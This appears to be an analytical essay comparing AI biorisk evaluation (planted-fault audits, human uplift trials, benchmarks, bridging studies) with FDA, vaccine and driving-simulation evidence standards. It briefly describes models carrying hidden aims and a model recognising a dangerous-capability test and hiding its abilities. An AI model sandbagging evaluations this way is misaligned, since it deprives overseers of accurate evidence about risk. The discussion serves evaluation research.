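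Evidence from planted faults would look incomplete under the Animal Rule's criteria. AuditBench helps with the second criterion because it includes several kinds of fault and several ways of planting them. The first criterion is the main difficulty, since nobody understands well enough how a hidden aim would arise in ordinary training to say which planted faults resemble it. The endpoint is also only indirectly related to the benefit, because an audit that finds a fault prevents harm only if the developer can then repair the model or decides not to release it.

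The FDA's Animal Rule requires drug companies to study an approved product in people when an outbreak allows, and AI developers could adopt a similar practice. Whenever they discover a serious fault that arose in ordinary training, they could keep a copy of the model and test whether auditors who haven't heard about the fault can find it. Unlike a smallpox trial, this would put no patients at risk, and developers could repeat it with every new auditing tool. But the test would include only faults that somebody had already found, so a tool could detect all of them and still miss the kinds that nobody has found yet. The FDA's comparison of seizure drugs in adults and children had the same weakness, because it included only drugs that had worked in both.

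## Human trials with harmless substitutes for a dangerous task

An animal study of a smallpox drug keeps a dangerous infection and replaces the patient. Researchers who want to know whether an AI model could help a novice make a biological weapon do the opposite. They study people who really are novices, but replace the weapon with something harmless that takes some of the same skills to make. (For hacking, the substitute can be a simulated company network.)

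In these uplift trials, the group without a model may still use the internet. A novice can already find textbooks, published methods and videos there, so the model's contribution is only the difference between the two groups' performance. Anyone who uses the result has to extrapolate from the harmless task to the dangerous one, and from paid volunteers to somebody who wants to kill people.

### Choosing a safe task

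Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, set out what a good substitute task needs. Above all, the task must be safe, even when a participant gets it wrong. It should resemble something an attacker would have to do, and few people should be able to do it without an AI model. Participants should be able to attempt each part even if they failed the one before. Investigators should score the outcome by measurement and rely as little as possible on opinion.

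A trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time, even if the model were no help. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and either two or three without it. (The paper gives three, but its counts add up to two.) Staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes the comparison less clear.

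The researchers concluded that their task had been too easy. They also advised others to focus on observing how people use a model, because trials like theirs would rarely be large enough for statistical tests. Before they published this advice, another team had run a trial with 153 people.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited adults around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of experience with the main laboratory techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, four hours a day, five days a week.

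The study randomly assigned 76 people to the internet group and 77 to the model group. The model group could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers normally used as safeguards. Firewalls blocked the internet group from using any language models. Everyone had first taken a four-hour course in using language models.

Participants had five tasks, starting with micropipetting (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid). Three others (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) formed a core sequence that stood in for building a virus from its genetic code. The virus was harmless and couldn't reproduce by itself. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and equipment they needed. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

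Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Models and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks (main endpoint) | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, and the model group also finished it about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, a statistically significant difference. But excluding people who dropped out can upset the balance between groups that randomisation created.

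Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final one of molecular cloning.

### Four completions against five

The main result depends on the nine people who finished, four in the model group and five in the internet group. If two more people in the model group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, above the internet group's 6.6%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the novices' chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

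The team had planned for far higher completion rates, 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the model group. Only 6.6% of the internet group completed the task. If models had doubled the odds of success from that rate, about 12% of the model group would have completed it. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and would have needed more than 600 people to have an 80% chance.

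Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together after the trial. The model uses the results on each task to help estimate the others, much as the FDA's statisticians borrowed adult data for belimumab, and it allows for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that AI models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of at least some benefit.

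This pooled figure probably measures the models' effect better than the main result does, because it draws on hundreds of task results. But the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people finished, and much of the data behind the figure comes from the easier tasks, where more people succeeded. A model that helps novices keep cells alive may not help them with harder work. Neither the pooled figure nor the main result supports the claim that models do not help novices.

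Averages also hide differences between participants. In the internet group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with the roughly 1% expected if success on one task were unrelated to success on the others. The successes were therefore concentrated in a few able people. An average over all novices is a poor guide to how much a model helps the able ones, who would be most likely to succeed at something dangerous.

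### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Some people read the result as evidence for how important *tacit knowledge* is, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this view.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another cause in the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Their analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, looked at molecular cloning. Participants in this task had to choose the right materials from a stock before doing anything by hand, and a model could in principle have made that choice for them.

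The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 used both a workable combination and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56. The lower rate had made the manual work look like the main obstacle.

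The 41% may overstate everyone else's manual skill, because people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. Still, the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift even if the novices had no more manual skill than before.

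Some scientists at SecureBio, including Mak, doubt that inexperience offers much protection. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial's results partly support this. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which the organisers had expected to be difficult without a teacher, but only 12% managed virus production.

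### Why novices did so much better at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with LLMs were right just over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The paper calls the first group 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their success rate was about three and a half times as high.

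On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices using AI models outscored experts who had only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing problems in laboratory work, novices with models scored 28%, experts 22% and novices without models 5%. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them.

Both studies used models of about the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the gap. But the studies measured very different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers, which a model can supply by itself, and novices would often have scored higher by copying the best model's answers. In the laboratory, participants had to know what to ask, notice bad advice and carry out the good advice by hand. Experts had also written many of the computer problems, which therefore already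 contained technical terms and details that a novice might leave out.

One result suggests that some of the benefit of using models comes from finding the right source. When the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper for a long virology problem, the advantage disappeared. Participants with models scored 53%, and those without scored 58%.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)* advises against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer studies and laboratories. It recommends measuring separately how much a model helps people find information, plan, solve problems, do the physical work and recover from failure. Separate measurements would have helped here, because the single success rate for molecular cloning didn't distinguish between choosing the wrong materials and mishandling the right ones.

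### Benchmarks as surrogates

AI developers usually rely on *benchmarks*, which are cheaper than either kind of study. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that the model answers without any human participant. The score is a surrogate endpoint for the help a real person would get from the model. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) found that benchmarks made up about 40% of the biological tests Anthropic had reported, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

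Ho and Berg argue that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. Some questions also imitate the real problem poorly. One benchmark asks models to find errors that its makers inserted into published laboratory methods, although an attacker could read the correct version. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* adds that tests built from images selected for scientific papers may not capture how ambiguous ordinary laboratory results are.

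The Active Site trial supports the warning about high scores. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, notes in an essay for METR, which evaluates AI models, that o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on problems in their own specialties. Participants in the trial had access to o3, but four of 77 completed the core tasks.

### What forecasters had predicted

Before anyone knew the results, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The forecasters included biosecurity experts, virologists and *superforecasters*, who have a record of accurate predictions.

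| | Internet alone | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30), median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17), median | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial is strong evidence against the forecast of 27%. If the true rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer completions among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The trial is much weaker evidence against the forecast relative increase, because a rise from 12% to 27% is a 2.25-fold increase, which lies inside the trial's interval. The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate, but the relative increase they expected, from 30% to 40%, is close to the pooled estimate.

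Forecasters also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. After seeing the results, they lowered their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without. But they predicted that only 7% of the model group would succeed in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those figures look low now that newer models avoid some of the errors that held participants back, although the forecasters' predictions for the first trial were too high.

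### Were these the right people and conditions?

Some critics think novices are the wrong people to study. Trained biologists know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a new model first. Some past attackers also had scientific training. If developers wait for uplift to appear among novices, they may recognise the danger too late.

Novices are far more numerous, though, so even a small chance of success for each could matter. Righetti agrees that the trial directly addressed only one threat, and wants trials with experts as well. These are harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and vary more in skill than novices, and because success at original research is hard to define. One solution to the variation in skill is for each expert to do two matched tasks in random order, one with a model and one without. The objection is a good reason to run trials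 with experts, but it does not undermine the findings about novices.

Other critics object to the restrictions on participants, who could not email a scientist, post a question on a forum or study at home, and had only eight weeks. An attacker would not face these limits and might be more determined than a student paid by the hour. On the other hand, the organisers supplied a laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and gave participants models without the usual safeguards. Ho and Berg had warned before the trial that laboratory studies could overestimate or underestimate the risk for reasons like these.

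The ban on outside help applied to both groups, so lifting it would not necessarily increase the measured uplift. People without a model might gain more from asking an expert, which would narrow the gap.

Participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of unhealthy cells might have helped a model diagnose the problem. Participants in the model group who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture. This is only weak evidence that heavier use would not have helped, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

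### Keeping up with the models

The most serious objection to using the result today is its age. Developers released four frontier models during the trial, and the paper came out six months after the trial ended. The result applies to mid-2025 models and cannot show that the models of late 2026 are safe.

Righetti proposes running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run on each new model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a leading biology benchmark, but it took a team of four more than a year. The proposal also depends on the developer being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem. This doesn't work for an open-weight model, because anyone can download and keep it.

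Researchers reported new trials of planning in the second half of 2026, but apparently published no laboratory trial with that year's models. In July, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reported a large study that began at Amazon. Non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and experts scored the plans without knowing who had used a model. The researchers defined in advance what would count as material uplift and confirmed it only for radiological attacks.

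One group in that study planned without a model on the first day and revised its plans with one on the second. No group revised its plans without a model, so any improvement could be partly due to the extra day. The comparison between people who started with a model and those who started without one avoids this problem.

The AI developer Reflection described a much smaller trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Twenty novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The company admits that the estimates are uncertain and that one outlier affected them, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial cannot support this conclusion, because twenty people are too few to rule out a substantial effect and comparing two models does not measure how much either helps beyond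 what the internet already provides. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 partly leave out the human novice. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation in which the model itself had to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow on three harmless organisms. If laboratory equipment can follow a model's instructions directly, a novice's lack of manual skill will offer less protection, and trials in which people do all the work by hand will understate the risk.

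## Bridging studies between populations and between models

The Active Site trial tested models from mid-2025, and its results may not apply to the more capable ones released since. Drug companies have a similar problem when they want to sell a medicine in a new country. They have results from large trials elsewhere, but local patients may respond differently, and repeating every trial would be slow and expensive. They can instead run a *bridging study*, a small study that links the existing results to the new population through a shared measurement.

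### What ICH E5 requires

The international guideline on bridging, ICH E5, appeared in Europe as EMA's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998). It divides the reasons two populations might respond differently into *intrinsic* factors in the patient's body, such as genes, weight and kidney function, and *extrinsic* factors in the surroundings, such as diet, smoking, medical practice and the way local doctors run trials.

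A drug is more likely to be sensitive to these factors if a small change in dose has a large effect, or if the body breaks it down mainly through one enzyme that varies genetically between people.

The less sensitive the drug and the more alike the regions, the less new evidence the company needs. It may need none if the drug is insensitive and medical practice is similar. For a sensitive drug of a familiar type, a short study of a measure such as blood pressure may be enough. If the type is unfamiliar, medical practice differs or the right dose is in doubt, the company will usually need to run a controlled trial, though one is normally enough.

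If patients in the new region respond in the same way, the foreign results carry over. If they need a different dose to get similar benefit and safety, the results can often still carry over at the adjusted dose. If the study fails to confirm that the drug is safe and effective, the company needs further clinical trials. The guideline's example of a real difference is ACE inhibitors, which lower blood pressure less in black patients.

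### The COVID-19 vaccine for children

Pfizer and BioNTech used *immunobridging*, which compares antibody levels, to extend their COVID-19 vaccine to children aged 5 to 11. The reference was a trial of about 44,000 people aged 12 and over, in which the vaccine was 91.2% effective among those aged 16 to 55.

To find a dose, the companies first gave 48 children 10, 20 or 30 micrograms. They chose 10, a third of the adult dose, based on side effects and antibody levels (*Evaluation of the BNT162b2 Covid-19 Vaccine in Children 5 to 11 Years*). They then measured how far a laboratory could dilute each child's blood serum before it stopped neutralising half of the virus. This dilution is the *titre*, and a higher titre means a stronger response.

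Ball (2021), in *FDA Review of Effectiveness and Safety of Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine*, reports an average titre of 1,198 in 264 children and 1,147 in 253 people aged 16 to 25 who had received the adult dose. The ratio was 1.04, with a 95% interval from 0.93 to 1.18.

To pass, the lower end of the interval had to be above 0.67, which ruled out a response more than a third weaker than that of the young adults. The ratio also had to be at least 1. Without this second condition, a vaccine with a clearly weaker response could have passed in a large enough study, for example with a ratio of 0.80 and an interval from 0.72 to 0.89. Another criterion compared the share of people in each group whose antibodies rose at least fourfold, which was 99.2% in both.

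The trial also checked the vaccine's effectiveness directly by randomly assigning some children to a placebo. Three of 1,305 vaccinated children caught COVID-19, compared with 16 of 663 on placebo, so the vaccine was 90.7% effective. This is very close to the adult figure, but the confidence interval runs from 67.7% to 98.3% because the estimate depends on only 19 infections. The antibody comparison was much more precise because every blood sample contributed to it.

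Protection looked weaker in everyday use. *Effectiveness of the BNT162b2 vaccine in preventing morbidity and mortality* (Ebrahim, Blose and colleagues, 2023) pooled observational studies and estimated that the vaccine was 65% effective against infection and 76% against hospital admission. The 65% comes from an odds ratio, while the review's absolute figures, 294 infections per 1,000 unvaccinated children and 127 per 1,000 vaccinated children, give a 57% reduction.

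Bias may explain part of the drop, since 19 of the review's 24 observational studies had a serious risk of bias. The virus had also changed. Most infections in the trial occurred in July and August 2021, while the later studies covered the period when the Delta and Omicron variants dominated. The main antibody test had used an early strain, and in a subset of 34 vaccinated children, titres against Delta were already about 20% lower than against that strain.

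The bridge from young adults to children may still have been sound. A ratio of 1.04 suggests that the vaccine protected both groups about equally well, but not that 91% protection would last in either group. A bridging study applies the reference result to the new group, including any part of that result that is out of date.

Immunobridging changed the dosing for children aged six months to four years. The companies had tried two doses of 3 micrograms, and the antibody results led them to test a third (*COVID-19 Epidemiology, Immunity, and Vaccine Development in Children*). After three doses, the children's antibody titres met the standard set by young adults after two doses.

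Antibody levels do not measure side effects. About 3,100 children aged 5 to 11 had received the vaccine by the time of the FDA's review, and none had developed myocarditis, a heart inflammation already known to be a risk in older recipients. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, even if the follow-up was long enough to catch every case. The FDA's review therefore lists four further safety studies to follow authorisation.

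Vaccine makers also use antibodies to bridge from one version of a product to the next. In children under five, a version updated for Omicron produced titres against that variant 1.95 times as high as the original vaccine did, according to *Bivalent Omicron BA.4/BA.5 BNT162b2 Vaccine in 6-Month- to <12-Year-Olds*. However, the children given the updated version had received four doses and the others only three, so the extra dose may account for some of the difference.

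### When a surrogate can carry the bridge

A treatment that raises a surrogate should also improve the outcome. A correlation between the two does not show this, since people with high antibody levels might get ill less often simply because they are healthier. Investigators can learn whether it is true only from trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. The surrogate should also capture most of the treatment's effect on the outcome, the relationship should hold in the new population, and laboratories should measure the surrogate in the same way in both populations.

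Suppression of extra heartbeats by encainide and flecainide failed as a surrogate for preventing sudden death, although the extra heartbeats may well have identified patients at higher risk of it. Suppose a company had run a bridging study of flecainide in a new country and found that it suppressed extra heartbeats just as well there. The study would have succeeded by its own standard, and patients there would have received a drug that raised their risk of death. A bridging study can detect a difference between populations, but it can't correct an invalid surrogate.

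### SecureBio's correlates of uplift

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* proposes keeping up with new AI models by calibrating cheap tests against a few expensive trials, then using the tests to estimate the uplift from each model. It calls such tests *correlates of uplift*, after the "correlates of protection" that vaccine researchers use.

The proposal is part of a ranking of evidence about whether AI increases biological risk:

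| Tier | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theoretical arguments | Rarely convince a sceptic |
| 2 | Tests of the model, including benchmarks | Uncertain connection to real harm |
| 3 | Human uplift trials | Slow and expensive |
| 4 | Actual incidents and near misses | Come too late, and the cause may be unclear |

Even after an attack, investigators might struggle to show that the attacker had needed the model. SecureBio expects the first people to misuse AI in this way to be those who could almost have managed without it.

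The ranking is reasonable if the studies are equally good and equally recent. SecureBio recognises that a trial with ten people can be less informative than a careful benchmark. A large trial of an old model may also be less informative about a developer's new model than a test conducted last week.

SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a large trial. But Righetti's essay for METR gives estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks, one below and one above the cost of the Active Site trial. Benchmarks save money mainly through reuse, because running an existing one on another model is much cheaper than recruiting another 150 people.

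In a bridging study, researchers would go through a trial's records, find where the model helped or misled people, and look for a test of the ability involved. Rodriguez and colleagues have done some of this work for molecular cloning in the Active Site trial.

Suppose a test showed that a newer model would have led 54 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials to a workable choice, instead of 29. If 41% of them then succeeded at the manual work, as in the trial, about 22 people would have finished instead of 12, raising the success rate for the whole group of 77 from 16% to 29%. This estimate assumes that the people who originally chose wrongly were as skilled at the manual work as those who chose correctly.

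SecureBio's comparison of benchmarks with antibody tests makes benchmarks seem more informative than they are. A laboratory measures antibodies in a child who has already had the vaccine, so the result reflects how the child's body responded, whereas a benchmark score describes the model before anyone has used it. SecureBio's other comparison, with testing a drug in a dish, is closer.

E5's distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic factors is also useful for comparing models. Two models may differ in their abilities, which are intrinsic, and in extrinsic factors such as the software people use to reach them, the safeguards in place and the users' skill. Researchers often run benchmarks through a programming interface, or API, while most people use an app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns against assuming that the results will match.

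Uplift also depends on who is using the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting it separately for different types of user, because a lone novice may lack the manual skill to use good advice, while an organised group can pool its skills and equipment. A bridge calibrated on novices would therefore not show how much a model helps such a group.

### A bridge with hypothetical numbers

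Suppose researchers have run three identical trials, each with a different model. The models scored 40, 55 and 70 on a benchmark. They raised the novices' success rate by 2, 5 and 8 percentage points over the internet alone. These results lie on a straight line:

uplift = 0.2 × score − 6

A new model scores 80, so the line predicts an uplift of 10 points. If the developer had decided in advance to add safeguards at 15 points, the model would appear safely below the limit.

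But each trial result is uncertain. With 150 people in each group and a success rate of around 10%, the standard error of each uplift figure is about 3.5 points. The 95% interval for the predicted uplift runs from about 1 to 19 points, so the developer can't rule out an uplift above the limit. Trials four times as large would narrow the interval to 5.5–14.5 points, with the upper end just below the limit, but each would need 1,200 people.

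Even this interval assumes that the new model follows the same line as the old ones. The table below shows what could happen if it does not.

| New model | Benchmark score | Predicted uplift | True uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better at the same things | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Can also diagnose problems from photographs | 80 | 10 | 25 |
| Trained on questions like those in the benchmark | 95 | 13 | 8 |
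| Trained to do badly on such questions | 50 | 4 | 10 |

The second model has gained an ability that the benchmark does not cover. If the benchmark consists of written questions, the model's score will not reflect its skill at looking at a dish of cells and explaining why they are dying. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks that test how well models interpret raw experimental data. Adding such a benchmark would help, but researchers would need new human trials to learn how much uplift a given score on it represents.

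The other two failures come from training towards the test. Companies usually want high scores, but on a test of dangerous abilities a low score may spare them from adding safeguards. SecureBio warns that a company could suppress a model's performance on such a test while the underlying ability kept growing. A model that recognises the test might also hide what it can do. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train towards them, but also makes the test harder for outsiders to check.

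### Do better models produce better human results?

The proposal depends on whether people achieve more when the model they use scores higher. The best evidence comes from office work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 models or none. Experts graded the work out of seven.

On analysis and writing tasks, people working without a model received an average grade of 3.52. Merali also had the models do these tasks alone, in effect making a benchmark from the same work. The models' grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models scored above 6. But people using the models averaged about 4.35 regardless of which model they had, so they improved the weaker models' work and made the strongest models' work worse.

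A bridge based on the models' own grades would therefore have predicted an improvement in quality that did not occur. Newer models did cut the time per task, by about 8% for each year of progress. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), an earlier experiment with 300 translators, found that tasks took 12.3% less time for each tenfold increase in training computation. The same models can improve steadily on one endpoint and not at all on another.

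In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), models with higher benchmark scores tended to help programmers more, but models with very different scores sometimes helped almost equally. The sessions lasted only 35 minutes, which may have been too short for differences to appear.

In biology, Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between models and the novices using them varied widely between tests. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices using models scored 25%. On a test about human pathogens, both scored 41%. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many fields, the average model scored 11% and novices using models scored 28%, although a few participants had found some of the questions online. No single conversion from model score to human score would have worked for all three tests.

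It would be risky to conclude from these results that benchmarks exaggerate the danger. Merali's participants could have submitted the best models' answers unchanged and received much higher grades. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. If people learn to trust strong models more, uplift could rise quickly without any new model, and a bridge calibrated on today's users would not predict the increase.

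For dangerous biology, there are too few comparable trials to fit a line. Gupta and colleagues list human studies since 2023 that differ in their tasks, participants and statistics, some with as few as eight people. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to a series. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), experts scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under the threshold of 2 set in advance. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, to be slightly less helpful and more prone to critical errors.

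Testing several models in the same trial, including older and weaker ones, would add data points to the line. Righetti notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so giving participants another model is straightforward. Researchers would still have to recruit enough people for each model, but the tasks, laboratory and type of participant would be the same, so differences in uplift would be much easier to attribute to the models.

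## Simulators of bodies, accidents and weapons

Engineers and physiologists often know the laws that govern the systems they study, such as how quickly a braking car slows down and roughly how insulin lowers blood sugar. They can put the equations into a computer and try cases that would injure somebody in real life. Regulators and governments already rely on such simulators of diabetic patients, road accidents and nuclear weapons. No known law connects a benchmark score to a novice's success in the laboratory, so researchers can link the two only by fitting a line through past trials.

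### How engineers decide whether to trust a simulation

The main standard for simulations of medical devices is V&V 40, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The FDA based its framework on this standard. *Computational modeling and simulation* (Mezher, 2022) describes the draft framework as a nine-step process. The final version, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (FDA, 2023), covers models built on physics, known mechanisms or other first principles.

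*Verification* checks that the computer solves the equations correctly. *Validation* checks the results against real-world measurements. A simulated heart valve could pass verification but fail validation if its equations treat a flexible artery as a rigid pipe. *Uncertainty quantification* estimates how far off the answer could be, given imprecise inputs and an imperfect model.

A company needs more of this evidence if its decision relies heavily on the simulation, or if a wrong decision would seriously hurt someone. For example, a simulation needs little evidence if it helps engineers choose which of two pumps to test first, but a lot if it replaces the test. The company also has to show that the conditions in which it validated the model are close enough to those in which it will use it, which is again a problem of extrapolation.

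### Virtual patients with diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. An *artificial pancreas* supplies it using a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that sets the dose. If the algorithm gives too much, blood sugar can fall low enough to cause a seizure, a coma or death, so researchers cannot deliberately test its worst mistakes on children.

Researchers at the University of Virginia (UVA) and the University of Padova built a simulator for this purpose. In 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of these algorithms, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. In simplified form, it calculates from moment to moment

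change in blood glucose = glucose from food + glucose from the liver − glucose the body uses − glucose lost in urine

In the simulator, insulin reduces the liver's release of glucose and increases the uptake of glucose by tissues. The simulator also includes sensor and pump errors. The algorithm under test receives the simulated readings and controls the simulated pump, much as it would with a patient.

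The simulator has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children under 11. Each is a set of numbers for traits such as body weight and response to insulin, which the developers drew from a joint distribution so that they occur in realistic combinations. According to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, the developers created the adults first, then generated the children and adolescents by changing *insulin sensitivity*, which is how strongly a given amount of insulin lowers blood sugar. The virtual children were therefore partly extrapolated from adults, and could be realistic only if the same equations hold for children and adults.

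A simulated day takes less than two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, so a developer can put all 300 patients through it in ten minutes. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists rare but dangerous events that simulations can include, such as a sensor that stops sending data, a meal the patient forgot to enter or a badly wrong estimate of a meal's carbohydrates.

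The simulator generally matched human data but had serious gaps. The 2008 version underestimated low blood sugar, the main danger when an algorithm gives too much insulin. In 2013 the developers changed how simulated insulin acts when glucose is low and added glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. Researchers then checked the new version against a clinical database.

Both versions also produced the same glucose curve for the same meal at breakfast, lunch or dinner, although real patients respond differently at different times of day. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that a 2017 version added this variation and closely matched readings from patients' glucose monitors.

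Exercise was another gap, and an important one for children, whose activity is mostly unplanned. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the UVA/Padova simulator omits exercise, and describes a different simulator that includes it. The second simulator's developers built its virtual population from 20 patients' data, then validated it with virtual twins of the same 20 people. This is a weak check, because a model is expected to fit the patients it was built from.

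I think the FDA was right to accept the 2008 version despite its faults, because the simulator replaced animal tests, not human ones. Algorithms that passed still went through supervised human studies before patients used them at home, so doctors could catch what the simulator had missed. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in patients, and recommends using the simulator to test extreme situations and rule out poor designs. A failure in simulation is a good reason to fix an algorithm, but a pass is weaker evidence that the algorithm is safe. In the 2008 version, a pass was weakest as evidence about overdoses, because a simulator that underestimates low blood sugar will let dangerous algorithms through.

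### A child steps into the road

Developers of self-driving cars turned to simulation partly because, as Kalra and Paddock calculated, they would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to learn much about the cars' fatality rate. Simulation also lets them study encounters that are too dangerous to stage with real people. To test whether a car stops for a child who runs into the road, engineers can pull a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked car on a test track, or simulate the whole encounter.

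If a car is travelling at speed v, starts to brake after a delay t and then slows at a constant rate a, its stopping distance is

distance = v × t + v² / 2a

A car travelling at 25 miles per hour (11.2 metres per second) and braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, has a braking distance of about 9 metres. Including the distance covered before braking starts, a car that reacts in half a second stops in about 14.5 metres, while a driver who takes a second and a half to react needs almost 26. If a child steps out 20 metres ahead, the car that reacts in half a second stops in time, and the slower driver hits the child at about 20 miles per hour.

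Engineers can measure braking on a track and predict it well. The delay before braking is much harder to predict, because it depends on how soon the software recognises a child who was hidden a moment earlier. A simulator that gave the software the child's position directly would underestimate the delay.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tests collision avoidance. The company stages encounters on a track, records what the car's sensors detect and uses the recordings to build simulations for testing new versions of the software. It also generates artificial sensor data, especially for encounters that are difficult to stage. It then checks the simulated results against track tests.

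Waymo's library contains thousands of scenarios in which another road user does something surprising. Overall, in each group of similar scenarios, the software has to perform at least as well as a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard. This standard is demanding because no human driver is always attentive, and because the model is scored on whichever of braking, swerving left or swerving right turns out best.

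The scenarios are not weighted by how often they happen, so the results can't predict a crash rate. To predict one, Waymo uses simulated deployments. In one of these, a human supervises the car on public roads, and the simulator calculates what would have happened if the human had not taken over. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) concludes that neither simulation nor driving is enough on its own to decide whether a car is ready.

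### Replaying fatal crashes

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) compares Waymo's software with human drivers more directly, by running the software in simulations of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017.

1. An outside engineering firm reconstructed each crash from police reports, photographs and other records. Its staff did not know what the study was for or that Waymo was involved.
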